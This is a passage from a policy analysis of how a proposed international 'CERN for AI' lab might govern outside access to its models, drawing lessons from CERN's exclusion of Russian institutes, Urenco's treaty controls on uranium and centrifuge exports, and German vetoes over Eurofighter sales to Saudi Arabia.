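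The Council's decision applied to institutions, so CERN ended all relations with Russian and Belarusian institutes but kept working with scientists of those nationalities who had an affiliation elsewhere. It also made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, an international body whose members come mostly from the former Eastern Bloc. In its resolution on JINR, the CERN Council (2022) had cited the convention's article on cooperation with other organisations. According to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting scientists, the Council later decided not to end its agreement with JINR, although restrictions from March 2022 remain. A laboratory in Russia could therefore continue to take part through an international organisation after Russia's national institutes had lost access. A joint lab that excluded a government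 would need a rule for international organisations to which that government belongs.

Critics objected that the decision broke with CERN's purpose. John Ellis, a physicist who worked there for 38 years, complained that colleagues at Russian institutes would lose access to data from the ATLAS experiment and perhaps the right to sign papers they had contributed to. Science4Peace, a group of scientists opposed to such sanctions, asked whether countries would still invest in shared projects if they might later be excluded. But Ukrainian physicists argued that continued cooperation would lend legitimacy to the Russian government, and one Council member rejected the idea that science could be separate from politics.

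Science4Peace's question matters most for outsiders who are asked to pay. Russia had helped fund the collider, yet CERN was able to end its participation through an ordinary notice clause. Russia got nearly a year's warning and could still read the results that CERN's convention requires it to publish. An outsider that lost hosted access to an AI model would have no such fallback unless the lab had also published a model. CERN could exclude Russian institutes from its experiments because it controlled the machines and the data. A joint lab would lose that kind of control over its model once it licensed the weights.

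### From open release to the lab's own service

Belfield points out that CERN's research has little military use, whereas frontier AI has serious implications for security. A duty to publish everything would be dangerous for a lab whose results might help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Centre for Future Generations' plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), therefore ties the form of access to how dangerous the model is.

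Under the European plan for a CERN for AI, the lab would begin by publishing its models, so that start-ups and small firms could build on work they could never afford to do. Some later models would be too dangerous to publish, for instance because of their capabilities in cyberattacks or synthetic biology. The lab would license the weights of those models to "qualified firms", which would fund its programmes in return. The firms could then sell finished products or fine-tuning services to their own customers. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the lab would keep the weights and sell hosted access itself, through a new product team.

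The sequence makes sense for successive generations of models, but the lab must classify each one correctly before release because it cannot recall published weights. Hosting every new model for some months first would give the testers time to find their mistakes. The plan makes this hard, because the lab would create its product team only once it had a model too dangerous to license. Hosting first would also delay the start-ups that open release is meant to help, and would cost money when the lab had little income.

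Weight licences carry a different risk. By definition, the lab would license only models it considered too dangerous to publish, and a thief who copied the weights from one licensee could publish them for everyone. If each licensee independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak would be 2 percent with one licensee, about 18 percent with ten and about 33 percent with twenty. Each additional licence would add less than 2 percentage points, which makes it easy to treat each one as routine.

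### Who would approve a release

Under the plan, a Scaling and Deployment Board of independent specialists, outside the executive director's control, would advise on how widely to spread a model. A Member Representative Board, with one political representative per member state, would approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions" proposed by the specialists. Each representative's voting weight would depend partly on how much their country had invested, and "major" decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The executive director and four other directors would run everything else.

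Petropoulos and colleagues do not define "significant" or "major", or say that every significant decision is a major one. They divide decisions this way so that politicians settle strategy but stay out of daily business, because governments that meddled in programmes might favour their own industries. An open release of the lab's best model would surely be significant. A tenth licence to the weights on the same terms as the first nine might not be, although the risk of a leak would already be about nine times as high as with one licensee. It is also unclear whether a contract to host the model for a foreign ministry would be significant.

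The definition of a "significant" decision would determine who controls outsiders' access. In the imagined lab, members A to E hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of the votes, and a supermajority requires two-thirds. If a licence for a foreign firm counts as significant, A can block it alone, because the other four hold only 60 percent. If it does not, the executive director can sign it even if all five members object, and their remedy is to replace the director.

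The lab could settle part of this in advance. The plan calls for a Safety and Security Framework that would set deployment rules for models above certain levels of capability. Management and the specialists would write it, and the Member Representative Board would approve it. The framework could require a vote on any licence for a model above a given level and could cap the number of licensees. A second document, the Responsible Governance Plan, would list the events that trigger stricter oversight, but the blueprint is inconsistent about who approves it. In one passage both the board and the executive director must agree to it, while in another the final approval could rest with the board. If the director's consent is necessary, the director could refuse a rule that moved licensing decisions from management to the members.

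The members approve decisions that the specialists propose, but the specialists otherwise only advise. It is unclear whether the members could approve a release that the specialists had declined to propose. A founding statute could require a published explanation whenever the members overrule the specialists' advice, which would at least make the disagreement visible.

### Members, partial members and outsiders

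The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later as full or partial members. Petropoulos and colleagues compare this to CERN's system of members, associate members and observers.

| Who | Say in decisions | Access | Price and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member state | Votes | Models in the upper security tier | The larger contribution; stricter standards, perhaps including democracy and human rights |
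| Partial member state | None stated | Cloud-run products and non-sensitive basic research | A smaller contribution; looser standards |
| Firm from a full member state | Advice only | Weights, if the firm qualifies for a licence | Funding for the lab's programmes; no access if it has worrying foreign ties or is under European sanctions |
| University or firm from a non-member state | None | Specific programmes | Strict security protocols |
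| Government of a non-member state | None | Whatever the lab publishes or sells generally | Unspecified |

Outside universities and firms could take part in research programmes, much as visiting institutes do at CERN, but this would not in itself give them access to the finished model. A Kenyan university, for example, might help develop a method for testing models and still have no right to test the lab's best one.

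The plan also treats hosted access in two ways. In the chapter on membership, partial members may have cloud-run products because these are less sensitive. In the chapter on research, the lab runs a model itself only when the model is too dangerous to license. The two are consistent if "cloud-run products" means the services of licensed firms, or if the plan assumes that hosting makes even a dangerous model safe enough for partial members. On the second reading, a partial member might pay for a service that the lab also sells to ordinary businesses. Its government would then gain little from joining unless membership brought a lower price or a guarantee against being cut off.

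CERN's approach is simpler, because an outside country can use what CERN publishes without holding any status there. Under the blueprint, an outside government would have full use of the lab's early models but might have less use of each later one. This would affect the poorest countries most, since they could run a published model on rented computers but might not be able to afford partial membership.

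### What licence income does to the vote

CERN's members pay for the laboratory according to their national income, and the convention does not rely on sales. The Council's vote on Russia could cost CERN skilled staff, but it did not put a large commercial contract at risk. The European AI lab would be in a different position. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that it would need €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of that for data centres. Most of the money would come at the start from the EU, the member governments and private partners. Three other sources would add to it:

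- companies would pay for programmes that interested them, often in return for part of the intellectual property;
- licensees would pay for models that the lab had not published;
- outside firms would rent spare computing capacity.

The plan warns that these sources are unpredictable and calls for cautious budgeting, so licence income would not be essential in the first three years. The pressure to earn it would grow after that. The plan assumes that AI chips last four years on average and states that the initial funding cannot sustain the lab indefinitely. If everything bought with the €25 billion had to be replaced every four years, the cost would be about €6 billion a year. The real figure would be lower, because buildings and power lines last longer than chips, but the members would still face a large bill just as the lab had its first valuable models to sell.

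The plan gives conflicting advice about how the lab should sell access to its models. The funding chapter recommends licensing unpublished models to trusted companies "rather than serving its own models". According to the research chapter, revenue from the lab's own service for the most dangerous models "could exceed program funding requirements", and the members could then share this revenue. One way to reconcile the two is to treat hosting as a rare exception. The lab would then normally earn its income by giving up control of weights, but its largest potential source of income would be the models that most worry its own specialists.

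Each form of access would therefore create its own financial temptation. Open release earns nothing directly, so a lab short of money would have a reason to call a harmless model too dangerous to publish. Licensing brings in fees without the cost of a product team or extra servers, so the lab would have a reason to license a model that the specialists would rather keep inside the lab. Hosting keeps the weights under the lab's control, but if it became very profitable, the members would lose substantial income by switching off a service that turned out to be dangerous.

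The timing of payment could make this worse. Under the plan, firms receive weights "in exchange for program funding". If a firm pays during development, the lab may have spent the money before anyone can test the model. The members would then have to decide whether to withhold the weights and break a promise to a sponsor, who might also own part of the intellectual property.

Weighted voting could strengthen the temptation to sell. Suppose that a programme in the imagined lab is €500 million short, three firms offer that sum for licences to the model's weights, and the specialists advise against the sale. If the members refuse, they must fill the gap in proportion to their shares, so A would pay €200 million and E €40 million. The damage from a stolen model would not fall in the same proportions, since criminals could attack E's hospitals as easily as A's. The states with the most votes would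 therefore have the most to gain from approving the sale. A, B and E could approve it with 73 percent of the vote even if C and D objected. The three smaller members, C, D and E, would all have to vote against the sale to stop it.

The plan's preferred legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research, because the EU can set one up quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputing, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. The rules for Joint Undertakings also allow a governing board to distribute profits among the members. Government representatives on the board could therefore approve a risky sale and then vote their governments a share of the proceeds.

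There are still good arguments for the lab to earn money. A lab that relied entirely on governments would be vulnerable to each change of government and would struggle to match American companies' salaries. Paying customers would show which products were useful. Income from hosting the model can also encourage caution, since a lab that earns money from its own service has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. The plan limits private influence by giving companies only an advisory role, and the independent specialists would have no share in the profits.

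Those protections would work better if the lab kept licence income from influencing the safety decision. The members could approve limits on capability before any buyer appeared, when nobody knew what a refusal would cost. Contracts with sponsors could promise a refund or hosted access if the specialists later found the model too dangerous to license. The core contributions could also cover every programme in full, and licence fees could go into a reserve for replacing chips. That would be expensive, and finance ministers would probably ask why the lab was leaving income idle. But a lab that needed a sale to balance its budget would find it hard to put the specialists' advice ahead of other considerations.

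### Belfield's partnership of allies

Belfield describes an American-led partnership that would distribute its model either through central hosted access or through a licensed body in each participating country. He weighs these options by security, speed and national preference, whereas the European plan bases the choice on how dangerous the model is. His scheme also gives each participating state a supplier on its own territory. The European lab would instead look for qualified firms, several of which might come from the same large country.

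Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, which could oversee the partnership, the transfer of the weights and the licensees that received them. In the European plan, a board appointed by the lab's own member governments is responsible for auditing the safety framework. An outside inspector would have less reason to overlook a breach by a profitable customer, but governments would first have to agree to create the agency.

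Allies' access would also depend on their rank. Belfield models his proposal on the American F-35 fighter programme, in which three tiers of partners received technology and aircraft according to what they had paid. The United States would have the fullest access to the AI model. Belfield also expects private companies to join as investors and profit from the partnership, so commercial pressure would come from inside it. Since he expects Washington to make the final decisions, that pressure would fall mainly on the US government.

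Belfield discusses access for everyone else only in a footnote on "access and benefit sharing beyond the participating states". Besides fairness and the exchange of data for benefits, the footnote also suggests a bargain over safety. Poor control of dangerous organisms in one country threatens others, so rich countries have a reason to help poorer ones manage them, as they do under the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety. The misuse of AI in poorer countries might similarly threaten rich ones. A government could then offer to police the use of AI on its territory in return for access, much as countries in good standing would accept limits under Intelsat for AGI.

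Outside countries would be in a weak position if his other proposals succeeded. His proposed Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certified AI regulation from importing the most advanced chips, which a state needs to train a frontier model and to run one for many users. An excluded state could not build its own model or make much use of a weight licence. Hosted access would be its only practical route to the partnership's best model, and the partnership could withdraw that access.

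### What Europe has set up so far

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for a European "CERN for AI" before the blueprint appeared, and in 2024 Belfield cited reports that the Commission was considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. No laboratory of that size exists. The EU's AI Factories programme supports start-ups and academic research, but in early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations put the limit on computing investment at €400 million per factory. That would have bought about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while American companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

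The European Future AI Initiative is closer to a joint lab, but its first-phase budget is only about a thirtieth of what the blueprint asks for. Its planned non-profit status would make it harder for members to pay themselves a dividend from a risky licence. Its founders have yet to settle the terms of access, which will have to cover who approves a licence for the model's weights and whether the lab's budget may depend on the licence fee.

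## Urenco and government approval of nuclear technology exports

The European plan for a CERN for AI does not define which decisions are "significant" enough to need the members' votes. Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations, has had a written list of such decisions for more than fifty years. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created the company under the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. All three must agree before its enriched uranium or technology leaves their territory. They have approved exports of enriched uranium to customers around the world, but have allowed only two other countries, the United States and France, to use the technology, under separate treaties.

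### The service and the machines behind it

Mined uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a reactor running, and most power stations need 3.5 to 5 percent. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each one separates only a little, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn. Uranium enriched to about 85 percent is suitable for a bomb. Bannink, a Dutch researcher critical of nuclear power who wrote a history of Urenco for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary, notes that most of the enrichment work goes into reaching the first few percent. A country with centrifuges for power-station fuel could therefore turn them to a weapons programme fairly quickly.

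Urenco sells uranium enrichment as a service. The customer owns the uranium throughout, and Urenco keeps only the depleted uranium. By Bannink's figures, a plant that can do 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year serves about eight large reactors. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, put Urenco's capacity at the end of 2012 at 16,900 tonnes, which would be enough for about 135 reactors. In 2018 it had 50 customers in 19 countries, most of which it does not name.

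Urenco's founders, like many supporters of a joint AI lab, wanted to depend less on the United States. Almost all of Western Europe's nuclear fuel came from American enrichment plants, and Washington did not allow its customers to reprocess that fuel to extract plutonium. With their own plant, the Europeans could decide for themselves whether to reprocess their fuel.

The member governments also gave their own customers priority in the Almelo treaty. Under Article III, Urenco must do its best to meet every order from a member's territory, and it has to meet the order if the member or its firms supply any missing finance. Customers elsewhere have no right to supply or to a particular price, whereas Intelsat's outside customers could count on the same rate as members.

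### The list of reserved decisions

The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) reproduces the Almelo treaty, which took effect in July 1971. It leaves commercial operations to the company and places a Joint Committee above it, in which each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous. Article II requires the committee to decide on any proposal for:

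- the transfer of information from the collaboration outside the members' territory;
- a licence to use that information, or inventions based on it, outside the members' territory;
- "the export outside the territories of the Contracting Parties of equipment or materials" from the collaboration.

The committee also rules on safeguards, secrecy, the sites of major plants and changes in the company's ownership, and can issue binding directives to the company. According to the *Governance* page on Urenco's website, the committee has no role in day-to-day operations. The board sets strategy and the executives manage the business.

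Read literally, the export clause requires three votes for every delivery of enriched uranium to a non-member, because the uranium is a material from the collaboration. The committee could instead approve a customer or a country once and leave the deliveries to the company. Outsiders cannot check the committee's records to see which it does, because an Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy rules override Dutch law on access to documents.

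The governments do not always read the clause literally. Between 1996 and 2009 Urenco's plants sent about 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium to Russia, and the Dutch government has argued that such exports are outside the committee's remit. Bannink replies that depleted uranium is clearly material the company has processed. His broader reading fits the words better, but it cannot prevail while the Dutch government opposes it, because each government has a vote on how the committee interprets the treaty. The treaty provides for arbitration, but any member can refuse it on security grounds.

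One government can block a new customer, but it can also prevent the other two from cutting off an approved one, because a directive to stop deliveries also needs all three votes. If the imagined lab copied this rule, E could block a weight licence alone and could also stop the other four members from ending one. A joint lab could avoid this by requiring unanimity to grant a licence but allowing any member, or perhaps any two, to suspend it.

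The Treaty of Cardiff, which the three governments signed with France in 2005, has a narrower list. Urenco had moved its centrifuge development and manufacturing into a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and the French nuclear group Areva, now Orano, was taking a half share in ETC. Article III of the treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), creates a Quadripartite Committee to supervise ETC. Each government again has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous.

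| Matter | Treaty of Almelo (three governments) | Treaty of Cardiff (four governments) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending centrifuge technology outside the members' territory | Unanimous vote | Unanimous vote |
| Licensing its use there | Unanimous vote | Unanimous vote, except for licences older than the treaty |
| Exporting enriched uranium | Unanimous vote | Not on the list |
| Changes in ownership or control | Unanimous vote | Unanimous vote |
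| Running the business | The company | The company |
| Leaving the treaty | After ten years, with one year's notice | After thirty years, then every ten, with one year's notice |

The preamble to the Cardiff treaty calls enrichment "a service activity" and notes that Urenco and Areva would remain competitors in it. The four governments therefore vote together on the technology, while exports of Urenco's enriched uranium remain subject to the Almelo rules. A joint lab could divide decisions the same way, with the members voting on any transfer of weights and management selling hosted access under standing rules. The Cardiff definition of centrifuge technology would be a useful template because it covers information, know-how, equipment and components, which leaves less room for dispute than MacAskill's phrase "when to release the weights".

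### Plants in the United States and France

In 1989 Urenco and several American electricity companies decided to build an enrichment plant in the United States. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, the Dutch economics minister expected the plant to open by the end of 1996 and said it would require an agreement on peaceful use. Urenco's American plant, in New Mexico, began operating in 2010.

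Urenco could sell enriched uranium to American utilities without moving any centrifuges, but building a plant in America meant sending centrifuges, and classified information about them, to a country that had made none of the commitments in the Almelo treaty. An interim agreement of April 1990, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Overeenkomst inzake de beveiliging van gegevens betreffende het gas-ultracentrifugeprocédé*, 1990), allowed Urenco to transfer only what it needed to obtain American licences and prepare for construction. It had a one-year term, which the governments extended in 1991 while they negotiated the full treaty.

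They signed the Treaty of Washington on 24 July 1992. The text appears in the German federal law gazette, as Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). Its main conditions are:

- The technology, the plant and the uranium it enriches may serve only peaceful, non-explosive purposes.
- The United States may pass the technology on only to the other parties to the treaty.
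- Classified information goes first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must protect it at least as well as the European governments do.
- The Americans may not lower its classification without the agreement of an agency acting for the three European governments.
- Only people whom the American commission or a European security agency has authorised may see it.

Hibbs and Rengifo describe the plants that use ETC's centrifuges in Europe and America as "black boxes". In principle, even a plant's operator has no access to the technology inside it. In practice, ETC has given some classified design information to a few people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had to judge whether the American plant was safe, and at Urenco's American subsidiary. The people who assemble the centrifuges also see some of it. The United States therefore got a working plant on its territory, but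 ETC kept the designs.

Under American law, data from the plant could count as Restricted Data, the category for nuclear secrets. The treaty therefore also guarantees Urenco and the three governments access to such data through a special procedure. Without that procedure, Urenco might have been unable to see information produced at its own plant. A joint lab with a data centre abroad could face the same problem if the host government classified the usage logs or a version of the model fine-tuned there.

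France needed a treaty because Areva wanted to replace its ageing enrichment plant with one that used Urenco's centrifuges. France has nuclear weapons, so the Treaty of Cardiff requires its government to keep plants with ETC's technology from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Those plants must also remain open to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Hibbs and Rengifo report that Germany and Britain ratified the treaty quickly, but Dutch lawmakers debated at length whether ETC would make it easier for other countries to get nuclear weapons.

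The four governments approved access by firm as well as by country. The Treaty of Washington covers one joint venture and one plant. When Areva later planned its own American plant with ETC's centrifuges, the governments concluded another agreement, the Treaty of Paris of 2011. The text kept by the Laka Foundation shows that this treaty builds on the Treaty of Almelo. A joint lab could likewise tie a licence for its model's weights to a named firm and data centre, so that approval for one French company would not extend to every company in France.

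These treaties partly settle whether an outsider needs both the members' approval and a national licence. In the Treaty of Washington, the European governments promise to permit the transfer and the United States promises to allow the technology in, but only as far as their laws and other treaties permit. A member that hosted a joint lab could make a similar promise, which would give outsiders some protection against an arbitrary refusal but not against a change in the host's export law.

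### Uranium for Brazil

A contract with Brazil tested the clause on exports of enriched uranium. Brazil had contracted with Urenco for fuel for two reactors, Angra II and Angra III, with deliveries due to begin in 1981. It intended to reprocess the used fuel and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reprocessing separates out plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so the Dutch government wanted strict rules on where and how Brazil would store it.

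The three governments and Brazil agreed on a compromise in the winter of 1977–78. If the IAEA had storage rules by the time Brazil was ready to reprocess, those rules would apply. Otherwise the four governments would agree on a temporary scheme. The Dutch parliament rejected this. According to the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978) of 7 February, members of parliament demanded firmer storage terms by 1981 and wanted every new customer to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its nuclear activities. On 4 March at least 45,000 people demonstrated in Almelo against expanding the plant there, and Bannink cites the Brazilian contract as an important reason for the turnout.

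The British and West German governments objected to new conditions on the sale to Brazil. They believed that other suppliers would gladly sell without such conditions and that Dutch hesitation was damaging Urenco's reputation. World demand for enrichment in 1977 was only about half of capacity, which gave them a commercial reason to worry. Some West German businessmen hoped the Dutch would refuse, because that would give them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau in West Germany.

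The Dutch had the formal power to veto the export to Brazil, but the CIA judged that they had little leverage, because their partners would probably supply Brazil without them even if that destroyed the consortium. British MPs assumed that their own government also had a veto. When one of them asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether he would use it, he replied, "There is no need for a veto", according to Hansard (1978), the British parliamentary record.

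Britain and West Germany would have had to break the treaty to leave the collaboration before the Brazilian deliveries were due to start. A member could withdraw only after ten years and with a year's notice, so the earliest exit was July 1982. Until then, no member could enrich uranium commercially with centrifuges outside the collaboration. The CIA forecast what the two governments might do, but its report is not evidence that they had decided to do it. The possibility still weakened the Dutch veto, because by refusing an export the Dutch risked losing their influence over all later ones. The Dutch government argued that it had to satisfy its partners to keep some influence on their nuclear exports.

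The dispute ended in September 1978. Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978) contains the notes that the Dutch ambassador and the Brazilian foreign minister exchanged in Brasília on 1 September. Brazil accepted safeguards on the uranium and on any nuclear material derived from it, including later generations, and agreed not to re-export any of this without West German consent. Three days later, in notes that the Tractatenblad printed under the same title, West Germany promised to obtain Dutch agreement before consenting to the re-export of anything from the Netherlands. Brazil could therefore apply to West Germany alone, and the Dutch kept a say through the West German government.

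On plutonium, the notes largely repeated the compromise that the Dutch parliament had rejected. Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies* describes a Brazilian commitment of January 1978 on nearly the same terms. The main gain was the Dutch ambassador's statement, which he described as the common view of all four governments, that one of the two storage schemes would be ready before any reprocessing took place. If the IAEA had no scheme two years before reprocessing was due, the four governments would start work on their own. The CIA gave 1985 as the year when the fuel would be due for reprocessing, so the work would have to start by 1983, two years after the deadline that the Dutch parliament had wanted. The notes did not require inspection of Brazil's other nuclear activities, and Dutch law did not require parliament to approve the notes.

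By February 1980, Urenco had signed a contract with Brazil but had supplied only its three member countries (Hansard, 1980). Bannink later listed Brazil among the countries that use uranium from Urenco.

The settlement also shows that approval by the partners did not replace the exporting country's own terms. Brazil exchanged separate notes with all three governments, and the Dutch notes applied to uranium from the plant in the Netherlands.

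The governments were more accommodating towards the United States, an ally. Bannink cites a 2014 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that the Joint Committee had agreed to the supply of low-enriched uranium for American civilian reactors even though those reactors might also make tritium for nuclear weapons. The US government regards making tritium as a military activity, and its policy is to use only uranium free of peaceful-use obligations for it. Urenco's lawyers argued that the reactors mainly produced electricity and that tritium was a by-product. It is not certain that Urenco's uranium was ever used to make tritium. Still, members can agree unanimously to stretch a rule on peaceful use for a close ally, and outsiders cannot easily challenge their reasoning because the committee's papers are secret.

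### The attempt to sell the company

Urenco has three equal groups of shareholders: the British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE. In 2013 all three were preparing to sell. The British government wanted to reduce the national debt, and the German utilities had lost interest in nuclear power, which Germany had decided to abandon. The Dutch government had opposed a sale in 2012 because of the risk of spreading the technology, but changed its position in 2013, partly because the shares would fetch more if buyers could acquire a controlling interest. Hibbs and Rengifo cite estimates that Urenco might be worth about $15 billion.

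The Dutch government attached conditions under which the three governments would keep the right to oversee new enrichment contracts, approve shareholders and the size of their holdings, veto later sales of shares, dismiss directors who created security risks and take away shareholders' votes. Other sellers and potential buyers replied that nobody would want the company on those terms.

Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would probably be safe, because the treaties make the governments, not the owners, responsible for the technology. Shareholders have no seat on the Quadripartite Committee, and the Treaty of Cardiff prohibits giving them access to classified information solely because they own shares. A new owner could get an enrichment plant in its own country only if all the Almelo governments agreed. Hibbs and Rengifo accepted, however, that shareholders from other countries might press for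 weaker oversight.

The Dutch conditions suggest that ownership gives a government some control that the treaty does not. Many of them concern contracts and directors, which a government can influence as a shareholder without a vote in the Joint Committee. By November 2016 the sale had stalled. Bannink attributes this to the difficulty of protecting the public interest on terms that buyers would accept. Urenco's website still lists the same three groups of owners.

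Members of a joint lab who needed money might also sell shares in it. The ban on company votes in MacAskill's plan would keep these shareholders out of decisions about the model's weights. But the more decisions the members reserve for themselves, the less investors will pay, so the founders should settle the list of reserved decisions before they offer any shares. If they wait, finance ministers will be negotiating the list with the buyers.

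### Where uranium and AI models differ

Enrichment resembles hosted access in one respect, which is that the supplier can cut off a customer. A power station uses up its fuel and needs new deliveries, which the supplier can stop. Hosted access gives a lab even more control because the lab can end the service the same day, whereas Urenco cannot take back fuel that is already in Brazil. A lab can also usually check the requests itself, while Urenco depends on inspectors to learn what happens to its product.

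Nuclear inspectors, however, can weigh a batch of uranium and measure how much uranium-235 it contains, and a missing quantity is a warning. The Brazilian terms, which extended to every later generation of nuclear material, relied on such measurements. A joint lab could similarly forbid customers to train other models on the answers they buy, but there would be no physical material to inspect. The lab would have to look for suspicious patterns in the requests and might not notice a customer who spread requests over many accounts.

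AI models also have no agreed numerical measure that corresponds to the level of enrichment. By convention, uranium enriched below 20 percent counts as low-enriched, so the governments can write a limit into a contract. Two answers from the same model may look alike even though one helps a chemist and the other helps a poisoner. The lab's members would have to set rules by customer, purpose and tested capability, all of which are easier to dispute than a percentage.

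Centrifuge designs resemble model weights more closely, since a thief can copy both. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan stole designs from the Urenco plant in Almelo and took them to Pakistan, and the technology later reached secret programmes in Libya and Iran. The Joint Committee had no chance to block this, because nobody had asked it for permission. Bannink recounts that the British were annoyed because the Dutch government officially told its partners only in June 1979, after newspapers had reported the theft. The Treaty of Cardiff requires each country's security agency to inform all four governments promptly when classified information is lost or may have leaked.

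Stolen model weights would be more dangerous than stolen centrifuge designs in one way, because a thief could run the model at once on rented computers. Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges, obtain uranium and run a plant, and the Dutch government concluded only that Khan had saved it considerable time. The theft of weights would also not show up in an inventory check, because the original file would still be in place. A joint lab would therefore need tighter security than Urenco had in the 1970s, even if its members never approved a licence for the weights.

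The black-box plants suggest a form of access between hosting and an ordinary weight licence. The lab could send an outsider a sealed computer that ran the model but kept the weights encrypted, much as ETC supplies centrifuges without their designs. The outsider would have the model on its own territory, where a foreign supplier could not easily switch it off. But the computer must decrypt the weights to use them, so their security would depend on hardware that a determined government could not open. An engineer who extracted the weights would have the finished model, whereas one who opened a centrifuge would still have to build another.

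## The Eurofighter Typhoon and the partners' power to block sales

Each of the four governments behind the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft, can stop a sale without a vote, whereas Urenco's governments decide on exports by unanimous vote in one committee. Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain all make parts for the aircraft, and each decides under its own law whether its parts may go to a foreign buyer. Germany used this power to hold up a Saudi order for more than five years and a Turkish one for more than two.

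### Four factories and four licences

Airbus builds parts of the Typhoon in Germany and Spain, BAE Systems in Britain, and Leonardo in Italy. The more aircraft a partner orders, the larger its share of the work, according to an old press text from the engine's makers on DefenceTalk. The UK government's *Multi-billion-pound support deal agreed as part of major UK export win* states that British factories make 37 percent of every aircraft. Each country has its own final assembly line, but every line needs parts from the other three countries.

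One partner leads each export sale, negotiates with the buyer and assembles the aircraft. All four partners must agree to any export, Turkish Minute (2025) reports, citing the news agency AFP. Each can enforce this through its export licences. When Britain sells a Typhoon abroad, German suppliers have to send parts to the British assembly line, and the German government can refuse to license them if it objects to the buyer. Companies can submit a preliminary enquiry to ask the government in advance whether it would license an export, so that they don't sign a contract they cannot fulfil. In sensitive cases the Federal Security Council, a committee of German ministers, answers the enquiry.

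Germany's control over re-exports extends to very small items. The Bundestag's *Deutsche Rüstungsdeals mit Saudi-Arabien und anderen am Jemen- oder Libyenkrieg beteiligten Staaten* (2023), a set of parliamentary questions and government answers, lists the re-exports Germany approved in 2022. Britain obtained consent to pass 60 rounds of 27 mm ammunition to Qatar, and Italy obtained consent for four combat-aircraft parts worth €28,094.

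A government can also block a sale without formally refusing it. In 2022 Germany turned down only one application for arms exports to Saudi Arabia, worth €588. This excludes applications that firms withdrew because approval was unlikely. The German government tells parliament about its final approvals but not about pending cases, so a buyer may wait for years without receiving a refusal with reasons.

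Most buyers get all four licences. Nine countries already fly the Typhoon, according to Airforce Technology's *UK and Türkiye sign Typhoon training and support agreement deal*, and five of them (Austria, Oman, Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia) are outside the partnership.

### Saudi Arabia's 48 aircraft

Janes reports that Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in 2007 for an estimated £20 billion, in a sale led by Britain. The last arrived in 2017. On 9 March 2018, BAE announced that the two governments had signed a memorandum of intent for 48 more (*BAE Systems' Memorandum of Intent between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the UK*, 2018). On 2 October, the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi was killed, and suspicion fell on the Saudi government.

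Germany refused to support the new sale because of the killing and Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, according to *Riyadh will expand international defence cooperation* (2024). Another obstacle arose in 2019, when a British court ruled that Britain's own licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia were unlawful, according to TurDef. Germany also made an exception for joint projects with allies, which let its companies keep supplying parts for Saudi Arabia's existing Typhoons. Saudi Arabia could therefore keep flying those aircraft, although the refusal stopped it from expanding the fleet.

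The three parties that formed a German government in 2021 agreed not to approve arms exports to countries fighting in Yemen. By July 2023 Saudi Arabia reportedly wanted to use its option on 48 Eurofighters, and Sven Giegold, a state secretary in the economy ministry, spoke of "enormous pressure" from Germany's partners (quoted in questions to the government from members of the right-wing AfD, in the Bundestag's *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien*). On 12 July Chancellor Olaf Scholz said there would be no decision any time soon (Shephard's *Germany to postpone decision on Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia*). Officials said this meant not before the parliamentary term ended in late 2025.

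The coalition did agree to allow other weapons for Saudi Arabia in individual cases, according to Times Aerospace's *Germany stalls Saudi Typhoons*. The AfD members also pointed to reports that Berlin had approved A400M transport aircraft, another joint European product, for the United Arab Emirates, which had also fought in Yemen. They asked why Saudi Arabia's Typhoons were treated differently. The government replied that it reports only final approvals.

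German foreign minister Annalena Baerbock announced the change of position on 7 January 2024 in Israel. She justified it by saying that the Middle East had changed since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Saudi Arabia was shooting down missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement fired at Israel, and she called it an "open secret" that its air force used Typhoons to do so. The economy ministry cited Saudi Arabia's stabilising role in the region, according to Al Defaiya's *Germany Lifts Ban on Further Eurofighter Sale to Saudi Arabia* (2024). Baerbock's Green party had led the opposition to the sale (European Security & Defence, 2024).

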